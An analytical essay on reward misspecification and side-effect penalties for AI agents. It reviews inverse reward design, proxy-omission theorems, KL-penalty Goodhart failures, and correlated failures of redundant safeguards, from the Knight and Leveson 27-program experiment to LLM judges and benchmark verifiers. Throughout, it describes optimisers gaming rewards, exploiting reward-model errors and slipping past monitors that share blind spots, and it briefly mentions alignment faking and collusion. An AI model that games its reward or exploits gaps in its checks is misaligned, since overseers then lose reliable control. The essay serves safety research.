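*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot, Rob, has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths. In one version, she trains a classifier to recognise the terrain and bases the reward on its output: 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Then Rob comes to some lava. Alice forgot that lava might exist, so the classifier has no category for it and labels each lava square as target, dirt or grass. If it labels a square as the target, Rob earns a full point for driving into lava.

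Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test an impact penalty. Suppose Alice adds one for damage to the ground and uses the same classifier to decide which squares are fragile. If the classifier labels lava as dirt, the objective rewards Rob for entering it and the penalty subtracts nothing. The penalty would do better if it compared Rob's condition with the baseline, because Rob's destruction would then count as a large change however the classifier labeled the lava.

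Their own solution is to treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. The robot assumes that she chose a reward that works well in the situations she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations, and β represents how good a designer Alice is. None of her situations contained lava, so her written reward is just as likely if lava's true value is −10 points as if it is 0 or 1. Rob cannot tell which value is right, so it plans for the worst case, counts each lava square as −10 and goes around the lava.

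In simulation, Alice designed the reward for maps of dirt and grass, and the researchers tested Rob on maps that were 5% lava. Rob entered lava much less often when it used this method than when it took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on the classifier's output, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

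Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline, because a reward is only high or low compared with something. If the baseline is staying put, Rob tends not to move when it is very unsure. The researchers got the best results by comparing plans with the average terrain Rob would have crossed in Alice's original situations, though they expected the best baseline to vary from case to case.

With this method, Rob distrusts anything Alice's tests didn't cover, so nobody has to list the lava. But Rob would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method treats Alice's mistakes as random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes to later work. If Alice consistently undervalued something in her tests, Rob would accept her judgement. Rob also needs sensors that can tell lava from dirt.

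### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the same kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes all draw on limited resources, so the robot eventually has to take from one to increase another. It keeps improving the attributes in its objective for as long as it can.

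The example is a recommender system, which chooses what people see online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table adds an invented starting point and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

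| Situation | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| Partway through optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End of optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| System keeps diversity and well-being constant | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| System keeps only diversity constant | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 10.9 | 17.3 |

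The proxy rises from 5.1 to 14.1. True utility rises at first, peaks halfway through, then falls below where it began. Someone who checked the system at that peak would have seen improvement on every measure they cared about except diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could still convert some of it into a better proxy score. This doesn't always cause great harm. In the table, the attributes can't fall below zero, which limits the damage.

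The damage can be unlimited if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it lie within a bounded region. The second condition means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad, and whether it holds depends on how people value the trade-off. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with a + b ≤ 0, and the proxy covers only a. If utility is a + b, the robot can trade b for a forever without making anyone worse off. If utility is 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, each extra unit of a adds less utility than the one before, and each lost unit of b lowers utility by more than the one before. Utility is then 0 when both attributes are 0, −18 when a is 3 and b is −3, and −146 when a is 5 and b is −5.

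Many things people care about probably resemble the second case, since a little more advertising revenue can't make up for a community that has collapsed. When both conditions hold, the result applies to every proxy that omits at least one attribute, whatever algorithm the robot uses. A better choice of proxy attributes may delay the fall but can't prevent it.

### The robot that changes nothing else

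Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider an impact-minimising robot, which has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy values the listed attributes correctly given those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the table, the system can then only shift resources between revenue and engagement, and can't make users' lives worse to increase revenue. Utility rises from 17.9 to 18.8.

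This is the best theoretical case for an impact penalty, because the outcome is good even though the objective is incomplete. But the robot has to keep attributes constant that its objective doesn't mention, so it must be able to detect changes in them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it can do this for every attribute, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a presumably large and unknown set of attributes.

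In the last row of the table, the designers include diversity in the penalty but omit well-being from both the objective and the penalty. The system keeps diversity constant and reduces well-being as far as it can. True utility falls to 17.3, which is better than the 14.1 without any protection but worse than leaving the system switched off. The theorem about omitted attributes still applies to any attribute that neither term covers.

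The guarantee also requires the proxy to contain no mistakes about the attributes it lists, so the result covers forgotten features but not overvalued ones. It assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, which makes comparing the world with its starting state harmless. In the sushi restaurant, the same comparison would make the robot take away the customer's meal. Finally, the guarantee relies on a strict limit instead of a weighted penalty, so the robot can't accept some damage for a large enough gain, as an agent with an ordinary λ can.

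Keeping everything else constant also limits the benefits. The system stops at 18.8, although 20 is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the system can reach the best state if a person regularly gives it a new objective, which trades some of the attribute people could most easily spare for more of the one they most want to increase. In the example, this takes two more rounds, with the system first trading diversity for revenue until both are 5, and then well-being for engagement until both are 5. But the person has to know about all four attributes to choose these trades, so someone who has forgotten well-being can't ask for them.

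### A plan that gets past both terms

A small example with invented numbers shows how a shared omission affects an agent's choice. The agent has three options, and λ is 1.

| Option | Reward | Penalty | Total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | **9** | −20 |

If A and B were the only options, the penalty would prevent harm by making the agent choose A over B, despite B's higher reward. But C damages something that neither the reward nor the penalty includes. C has the highest reward and a penalty as low as A's, so the agent picks C with or without the penalty.

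Changing λ doesn't help. A scores 5 − λ and C scores 10 − λ, so C is always 5 points ahead. Above λ = 10, the agent does nothing. Between 5 and 10, C is the only option with a positive score. The usual method is to lower λ until the agent does something useful, so the first action the agent takes will be C.

The agent chooses C only because the objective and the penalty both miss the damage. If the objective counted it, C's reward would be −20. If the penalty counted enough of it to rise above 6, C's total would fall below 4. In either case, the agent would choose A.

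### Why an optimiser finds rare gaps

A designer might accept this risk if plans like C were rare. Suppose that only one plan in a thousand does serious harm that both terms miss. An agent that picked a plan at random would cause such harm one time in a thousand. But an agent that compares many plans and takes the best one is much more likely to come across such a plan:

P(at least one harmful plan among n) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

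This is 1% for ten plans, 63% for a thousand and more than 99.99% for ten thousand.

The agent still has to prefer the harmful plan, and it often has a reason to. Avoiding harm usually takes time or money, such as five seconds for the detour round the vase or the price of a filter at the chemical plant, and a plan that skips the precaution saves it. If either the objective or the penalty counts the harm, the agent loses points, which may outweigh the saving. Otherwise the agent keeps the whole saving, so plans that skip the precaution tend to rank highest. In the recommender example, the system likewise gains by taking resources from well-being.

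*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem for learned rewards. A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad results, because optimisation favours the cases where the model most overestimates the reward. A designer who tests the objective and the penalty on a random sample of plans may measure a tiny error rate but learn little about the plan the agent will choose.

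An omission does little damage if the agent has nothing to gain from it, as with the sushi dish when there was no penalty. Agents with few actions, like those in SafeLife, also have fewer unusual plans to find. The danger grows as an agent can consider more plans and gains more from the harmful ones.

### Penalties on distance from a reference model

Designers of language models often use a penalty that doesn't list any features of the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and a language model is trained to score highly on it. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning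 that enormous errors are rare, but less rare than under an exponential distribution. Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly awards it a million points. If the trained model gives that answer once in ten thousand times, its average reward rises by 100 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. With heavy-tailed errors, the average reward can rise without limit while the answers become no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty lets true value rise without limit. Two open reward models seemed to be light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably do depend on true value. They also note that training may not lead to the high-reward, low-divergence models that exist in the heavy-tailed case.

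Later work has tried other measures of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. They prove that it limits how far the proxy reward can rise under a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. When they made a reward artificially heavy-tailed and trained a small language model on it with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept that score closer to the proxy reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a KL penalty also does not distinguish between reward a model has earned and reward it got by exploiting an error. The original model may also have faults that training should correct. In one experiment in *Wrong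 the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced accuracy from 98% to 82% because it held the model to the original mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepted.

### Asking how different instead of how good

Writing an objective and writing a penalty require different judgements, since a designer has to judge how good a state of the world is for the first and how different two states are for the second. The case for shared omissions assumes that people make the same mistakes in both.

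People may remember different things when they describe what they want than when they judge what has changed. Someone who forgets the vase when describing what makes their flat pleasant will probably notice the shards when comparing photographs from before and after the robot's visit. A deviation measure trained on many such comparisons might protect things that nobody would have thought to put in an objective.

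This helps with forgotten features that appear in the photographs, but not with an odourless gas or with lava that none of the photographs show. The designer still chooses which situations to compare, so the objective and the penalty can both omit the same situations even if the questions are different.

A computer could instead compare complete records of two states without human judgement. But the designer would then have to remove air molecules and other irrelevant details from the records, and if they forgot the fish tank when writing the objective, they may leave it out of the penalty too.

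### What an intact vase reveals about Alice

A penalty can also use information that the designer did not have to specify. Shah and colleagues propose that a robot should learn from the state of the room when it arrives. If Alice has been walking around the room for a long time and a vase there is still intact, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers all the ways in which Alice could have acted and ended up with the room as it is. It assumes that she acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses the best action when a lot is at stake. It then looks for the preferences, θ, that make the observed room most likely:

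p(room | θ) = Σ p(past actions that lead to this room | θ)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice has crossed the room five times. If she didn't care about the vase and had a 50% chance of breaking it each time, it would have had about a 3% chance of surviving. If she did care and had a 1% chance of breaking it each time, it would have had about a 95% chance of surviving. The intact vase is about 30 times as likely if she cares. The carpet looks the same however often she walks on it, so the robot learns little about whether she minds.

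The robot adds these inferred preferences to its specified objective. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that had only the specified objective, one with a penalty on any change in the listed features since the start, and one with a relative reachability penalty.

| Test | Objective only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Learning from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
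| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train that the robot could step on | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to pick, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the objective mentions the train | Passes | Passes if λ is small | Passes if λ is small | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, but the objective omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
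| Vase in a place Alice had no reason to pass | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In another case of interference, the robot with the penalty on changed features deliberately broke the toy train because the train's position kept changing. Both penalties also discouraged the robot from using up a battery, although Alice wanted the train to run. The robot that learned from the room could tell that she had probably used a battery to run it.

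Its one failure was the distant vase. Alice's normal route went nowhere near it, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal. The two penalties protected the vase because they compared states of the room and did not depend on what Alice had been doing. This supports the idea that different sources of information can lead to different errors, and suggests that a robot could benefit from combining sources.

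The robot did avoid the distant vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because she might have begun near the vase and walked round it. Knowing less about Alice improved the robot's behaviour here because it considered a wider range of possible histories. The method also worked fairly well when the robot guessed wrongly how long she had been in the room. If it overestimated the time, it still usually learned what to avoid, but it underestimated how much she wanted apples, since someone who cared would have picked more in that time.

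### What the robot still takes as given

Shah and colleagues gave the robot hand-coded features, such as the number of broken vases and whether the train was broken, along with an exact model of its environment. The robot could learn that Alice cared about vases, even though the objective ignored them, only because someone had made broken vases a feature. If that person had left broken vases off the feature list, the robot could not have inferred any preference about them.

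A designer may include vases in the robot's description of the world but forget to say that they matter, or may leave them out of the description. By learning from the room, the method can correct the first mistake but not the second. The penalty on changed features has the same limit because it used the same features. Relative reachability did not need a list of features because it compared complete states of the gridworld, though somebody had still decided what those states contained.

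Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-coded features with features learned by a neural network, and the known environment with a learned model for simulating actions backwards. In a physics simulator, their method could reproduce a particular skill from a single state of someone performing it well. Learning the features makes the designer's list less important. But the experiment tested copying a skill, and a network can learn features that are enough for a movement without including everything that people want left alone.

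Some preferences also leave no trace in people's behaviour. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. We want it there, but it is there despite what people do, so a robot that infers our preferences from the results of our efforts would not learn that we need it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a possible one for more capable systems. At the chemical plant, the system would learn little from the neighbours' past actions about how much they value breathable air.

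The robot can also infer preferences that people don't have. In the battery test, it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries lying around, because the two explanations fit the room almost equally well. The mistake did no harm there, but a robot with the wrong explanation might throw the spare batteries away. Shah and colleagues suggest dividing Alice's inferred preferences into her own task and frame conditions such as "don't break vases", so that the robot respects the frame conditions without doing her chores. They also suggest having the robot ask her when the inferred preferences conflict with the objective.

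Lindner and colleagues mention earlier methods in which a system asks a human overseer which features it may change. Asking the flat's residents would add knowledge the designer lacks. But if the system asks only about features on its list, it won't ask about the fish tank, which isn't on the list.

### Whether both terms have to be correct

A more general objection is that an objective and a penalty work together only if people specify both correctly. Dividing a hard problem in two helps when we can solve each part separately. If we can't choose the penalty's size without knowing how wrong the objective is, we haven't made the problem much easier.

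Even a perfect measure of harm may not be enough if the objective is wrong. Suppose the agent can choose only A or B, and the objective gives B a reward of 15 instead of 8. The penalty of 6 may be exactly right, but B still scores 9 to A's 4, so the agent chooses B and causes real harm for a benefit that doesn't exist. If the objective were correct, the rewards would equal the true values and the agent would choose A without a penalty.

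The objection is too strong if it means both terms have to be exactly right. In the example with the overrated B, the agent chooses A at any λ between 2 and 5. A designer who knows roughly how large the error could be may find this range. Capping the reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend, would also help, because no mistake could then raise B's reward above the cap. The impact-minimising robot does well with an incomplete objective, because no gain in the proxy can justify a change in anything else.

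A penalty can be very inaccurate and still work. Option C has a reward of 10 and a true value of −20, so the objective omits 30 points of damage. A penalty just above 6, about a fifth of that damage, would have made the agent choose A. How well the designer estimates the harm therefore matters less than whether the penalty covers it at all in the plans that the objective overrates. Someone who has already forgotten a feature is poorly placed to check this, which is a reason to ask a different person to write the penalty.

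## The 27-version experiment, and whether separate safeguards fail together

Having a second person write the penalty helps only if people who work separately make different mistakes. Software engineers tested this in the 1980s because N-version programming depends on it. In that method, several people write the same program separately, all the programs run side by side, and the majority answer counts. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

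### A million radar readings

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, fourteen were studying for a bachelor's degree, eight for a master's and four for a doctorate. Everyone worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

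They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different 200, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the finished programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such unusual radar events.

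The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1% of the time. The average was about 700 failures in a million. But the failures tended to fall on the same inputs:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

That makes 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed. With the same individual failure rates and independent failures, we would expect about 127. Knight and Leveson tested the difference with

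z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here n is the number of tests, one million, K is the number of joint failures, 1,255, and P is the probability that more than one program fails on a given input if failures are independent. The experiment gave a z of 100.51, where anything above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure in the million tests, but version 20 failed every time version 8 did. In a system that is safe as long as one of its two programs is right, adding version 20 to version 8 would therefore have achieved nothing. Version 22, the least reliable of the 27, would have been a much better addition, because it failed on only 36 of the 323 inputs that version 8 failed on.

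Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification.

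Voting still helped a good deal. A majority of three programs failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

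### The critics, and a replication

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main complaint was that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis thought a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition of the method, and that their programs were better than those from the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs. Knight and Leveson admitted this comparison might be unfair, since the UCLA team may have picked difficult inputs on purpose.

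The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own work and more testing might not have helped much. In a later study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. This is plausible, because someone who writes test cases can overlook the same case as someone who writes the program.

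Counting identical faults doesn't measure whether programs fail independently, because two programs can go wrong on the same input for different reasons. That is why a newer UCLA experiment with six programs only seemed to contradict the result. It found one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Many of the joint failures among the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code, which *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines. An objective and a penalty can likewise miss the same harm through different mistakes.

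The replication is more convincing than any of these arguments. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied failures in 20 programs that a NASA project had produced at four universities (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). According to Knight and Leveson, this group reached the same conclusion about independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was a member of the group.

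Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other problems. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

### Why strangers make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had built a mathematical model of this kind of pattern. They imagine that everyone who might have done the job writes a program, and define θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on input x. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input.

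Suppose we pick two programmers at random and they never meet. On a given input, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the answer we would get by multiplying the two failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Although the programmers make their choices independently, their programs do not fail independently, because one failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

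The same reasoning applies to designers who have to think of hazards. In a made-up example, one hazard in ten is hard to think of, like an odourless gas, and 55% of designers overlook it. Only 5% overlook any of the others. The average designer then misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% of hazards. Two designers who have never spoken both miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of them, over three times the 1% that independence would give.

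Even highly reliable programs can fail together. Littlewood and colleagues work through an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs both fail on 0.37% of inputs, rather than the 0.003% expected if their failures were independent. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time. Programs that are nearly always right fail on a few hard inputs, so difficulty varies greatly from one input to another. In an example of Eckhardt and Lee's, it would take seventeen programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, while a designer who assumes independence would expect to need five. If more than half of all programmers would get some input wrong, adding more programs makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

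Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to programs that people develop by different methods. An input that is hard with method A may be easy with method B, so there are now two difficulty functions:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can also be negative, and then both safeguards miss the same hazard less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the designer of an objective often overlooks odourless gases, while the penalty often fails to register delayed damage but is no worse with gas than with anything else. Each kind makes up a tenth of all hazards, and the miss rates are again 55% and 5%.

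| Two safeguards that each miss 10% of hazards | Both miss |
|---|---|
| The same hazards are hard for both | 3.25% |
| All hazards are equally hard | 1% |
| Different hazards are hard for each | 0.75% |

The two safeguards in the model can be of different kinds. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* applies it to a safety system with one software channel and one hardware-only channel. The practical obstacle is estimating θ. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen measured it in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*. Doing so takes a large number of independently written programs, as Littlewood and colleagues explain, but the designer of a household robot usually has only one objective and one penalty.

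### A blind spot in numbers

A simpler calculation treats some harms as completely invisible to both safeguards. Let c be the share of harms in this shared blind spot. Of the remaining harms, the objective misses a share a and the penalty a share b, independently. Then

joint = c + (1 − c) · a · b

If there is no blind spot and each misses 10%, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Now suppose that 5% of harms lie in the blind spot and each safeguard still misses 10% in total. The other 5 percentage points must come from the remaining 95% of harms, so a and b are both 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The two safeguards now both miss

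0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

of all harms. Tests of either safeguard alone would show no difference between the two cases.

| Share of harms in the shared blind spot | Each safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Almost all of the 5.3% comes from the blind spot, so reducing the blind spot helps most. Halving it lowers the joint figure to 2.8%. Halving the independent misses on both sides instead lowers the figure only to 5.1%, and adding a third safeguard with the same blind spot lowers it only to 5.0%.

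This is a special case of the difficulty model, with a difficulty of 1 inside the blind spot and the same low difficulty everywhere else. Real hazards probably have difficulties between those two values, since few are so obscure that nobody would think of them.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about current and proposed AI safety techniques. They take seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judge from the literature which conditions threaten which techniques.

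The conditions are:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it;
- a system generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

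The three cheapest techniques are also the most alike. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version in which an AI system gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two are also vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to the techniques' shared training process and shared assumption that judging work is easier than doing it.

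Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers change how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. According to the paper's summary table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. The remaining two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid many of the common weaknesses but would make systems more expensive or less capable. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the results. The paper's text mentions more weaknesses for these two than its table does, so their advantage is less certain.

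Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the usual ways. The 27 programs support this. Version 22 was unreliable, but it would have been a better backup for version 8 than version 20 was.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They did not measure how often any technique fails. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, so counting shared weaknesses does not measure how correlated the failures are. They also did not assess impact penalties, though at least two of their conditions seem to apply to them. A firm may lower λ because a cautious agent does less work, and Armstrong's helper is a loophole that only a very capable agent could use.

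### Errors that language models have in common

N-version programming was expensive because it meant paying for every version. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Developers can also use several models as safeguards, for instance to judge another system's behaviour. Whether this helps depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

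In an early test, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of several reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make it harder for a language model to exploit any one reward model's mistakes. These ensembles worked better than single reward models, and better still when their members had differed since pretraining, the first stage of training, and not just in the final stage. But language models still learned to give answers that scored well without being good, because all the members made similar errors.

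Later studies compared models with less in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Someone who picks the most accurate models for a panel may therefore pick models that fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language-model judges missed far more harmful actions together than they would have if their errors were independent. When a judge was paired with a fixed list of rules, their misses were close to independent, although the data could not establish independence.

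Using different methods seems to help more than using different authors, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. This is a reason to be careful if one language model writes the objective and another computes the penalty. A simple deviation measure such as relative reachability might be less accurate than a language model's judgement, but it might also be less likely to miss what the objective's author missed.

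### From 27 programs to one objective and one penalty

The experiment shows that keeping people apart is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. The students at the two universities had no contact, yet in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all the common faults involved programs from both. Likewise, a second designer who writes the penalty without seeing the objective may still forget the odourless gas.

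The ten-fold excess of joint failures does not carry over to an objective and its penalty, for which the figure could be higher or lower. The 27 programs all had to compute the same thing, whereas an objective and a penalty answer different questions, which should make joint misses rarer. But the students had a complete and carefully corrected specification, so the experiment left out mistakes in deciding what to ask for. An objective and a penalty are written without such a specification, so those mistakes could make joint misses more common.

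The two arrangements also respond differently when only one part fails. In an N-version system, the other programs can outvote one that is wrong. Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with a pair of programs, and the lights turned red whenever the two disagreed. In a penalised objective, a correct penalty can still lose to an inflated reward, as with the overrated option B. The joint formula counts only the harms that both terms miss, so it leaves out those that occur when just one term is wrong.

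Knight and Leveson also drew their inputs at random. An agent that searches for the best-scoring plan may hit cases where separate safeguards fail together far more often than random sampling would.

Designers can still borrow some of the engineers' precautions. They can test the objective and the penalty on different sets of situations, as Knight and Leveson did with their acceptance tests, so that a gap in one set does not leave the same fault in both. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how further debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Designers should also record which harms both terms miss, because each term's miss rate alone doesn't show whether they miss the same ones.

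For rare disasters, even that record may be impossible to obtain. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand times, and about 46,000 for once in ten thousand. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Anyone who multiplies two small miss rates for a catastrophe is assuming independence, which they cannot test and which was false for the 27 programs.

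## AppWorld and WorkArena, and the check that nothing else changed

Benchmarks for language-model agents let researchers test an objective and its side-effect check separately, because both exist as code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often in simulated software. After each run, a program called a verifier decides whether the agent passed. It should check that the requested change happened (the postcondition) and that nothing else changed (the frame condition). These two checks resemble the split between R_task and R_env for the household robot, but these verifiers return a pass or a fail instead of subtracting a weighted penalty.

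In one task from the AppWorld benchmark, an agent must request money on Venmo from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The postcondition is that each of them gets a request for the right amount. The frame condition rules out extra requests, changes to old ones, and any changes in the other apps. AppWorld simulates nine apps with data for about 100 users. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's verifiers compare the final database with hand-written assertions.

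In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) planted mistakes in correct runs to see which ones the verifiers would miss. WorkArena consists of browser tasks in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle incident reports and equipment orders.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers also use verifiers to train agents. The agent attempts a task several times, the verifier gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give a common formula for the strength of this effect:

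Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose an agent tries the dinner task four times. It gets one attempt right, sends a request twice in another, and fails the other two.

| Attempt | A if the verifier misses the duplicate | A if the verifier catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 |
| Correct, plus a duplicate request | +1 | −0.58 |
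| Failure | −1 | −0.58 |
| Failure | −1 | −0.58 |

If the verifier misses the duplicate, training reinforces that attempt exactly as much as the correct one.

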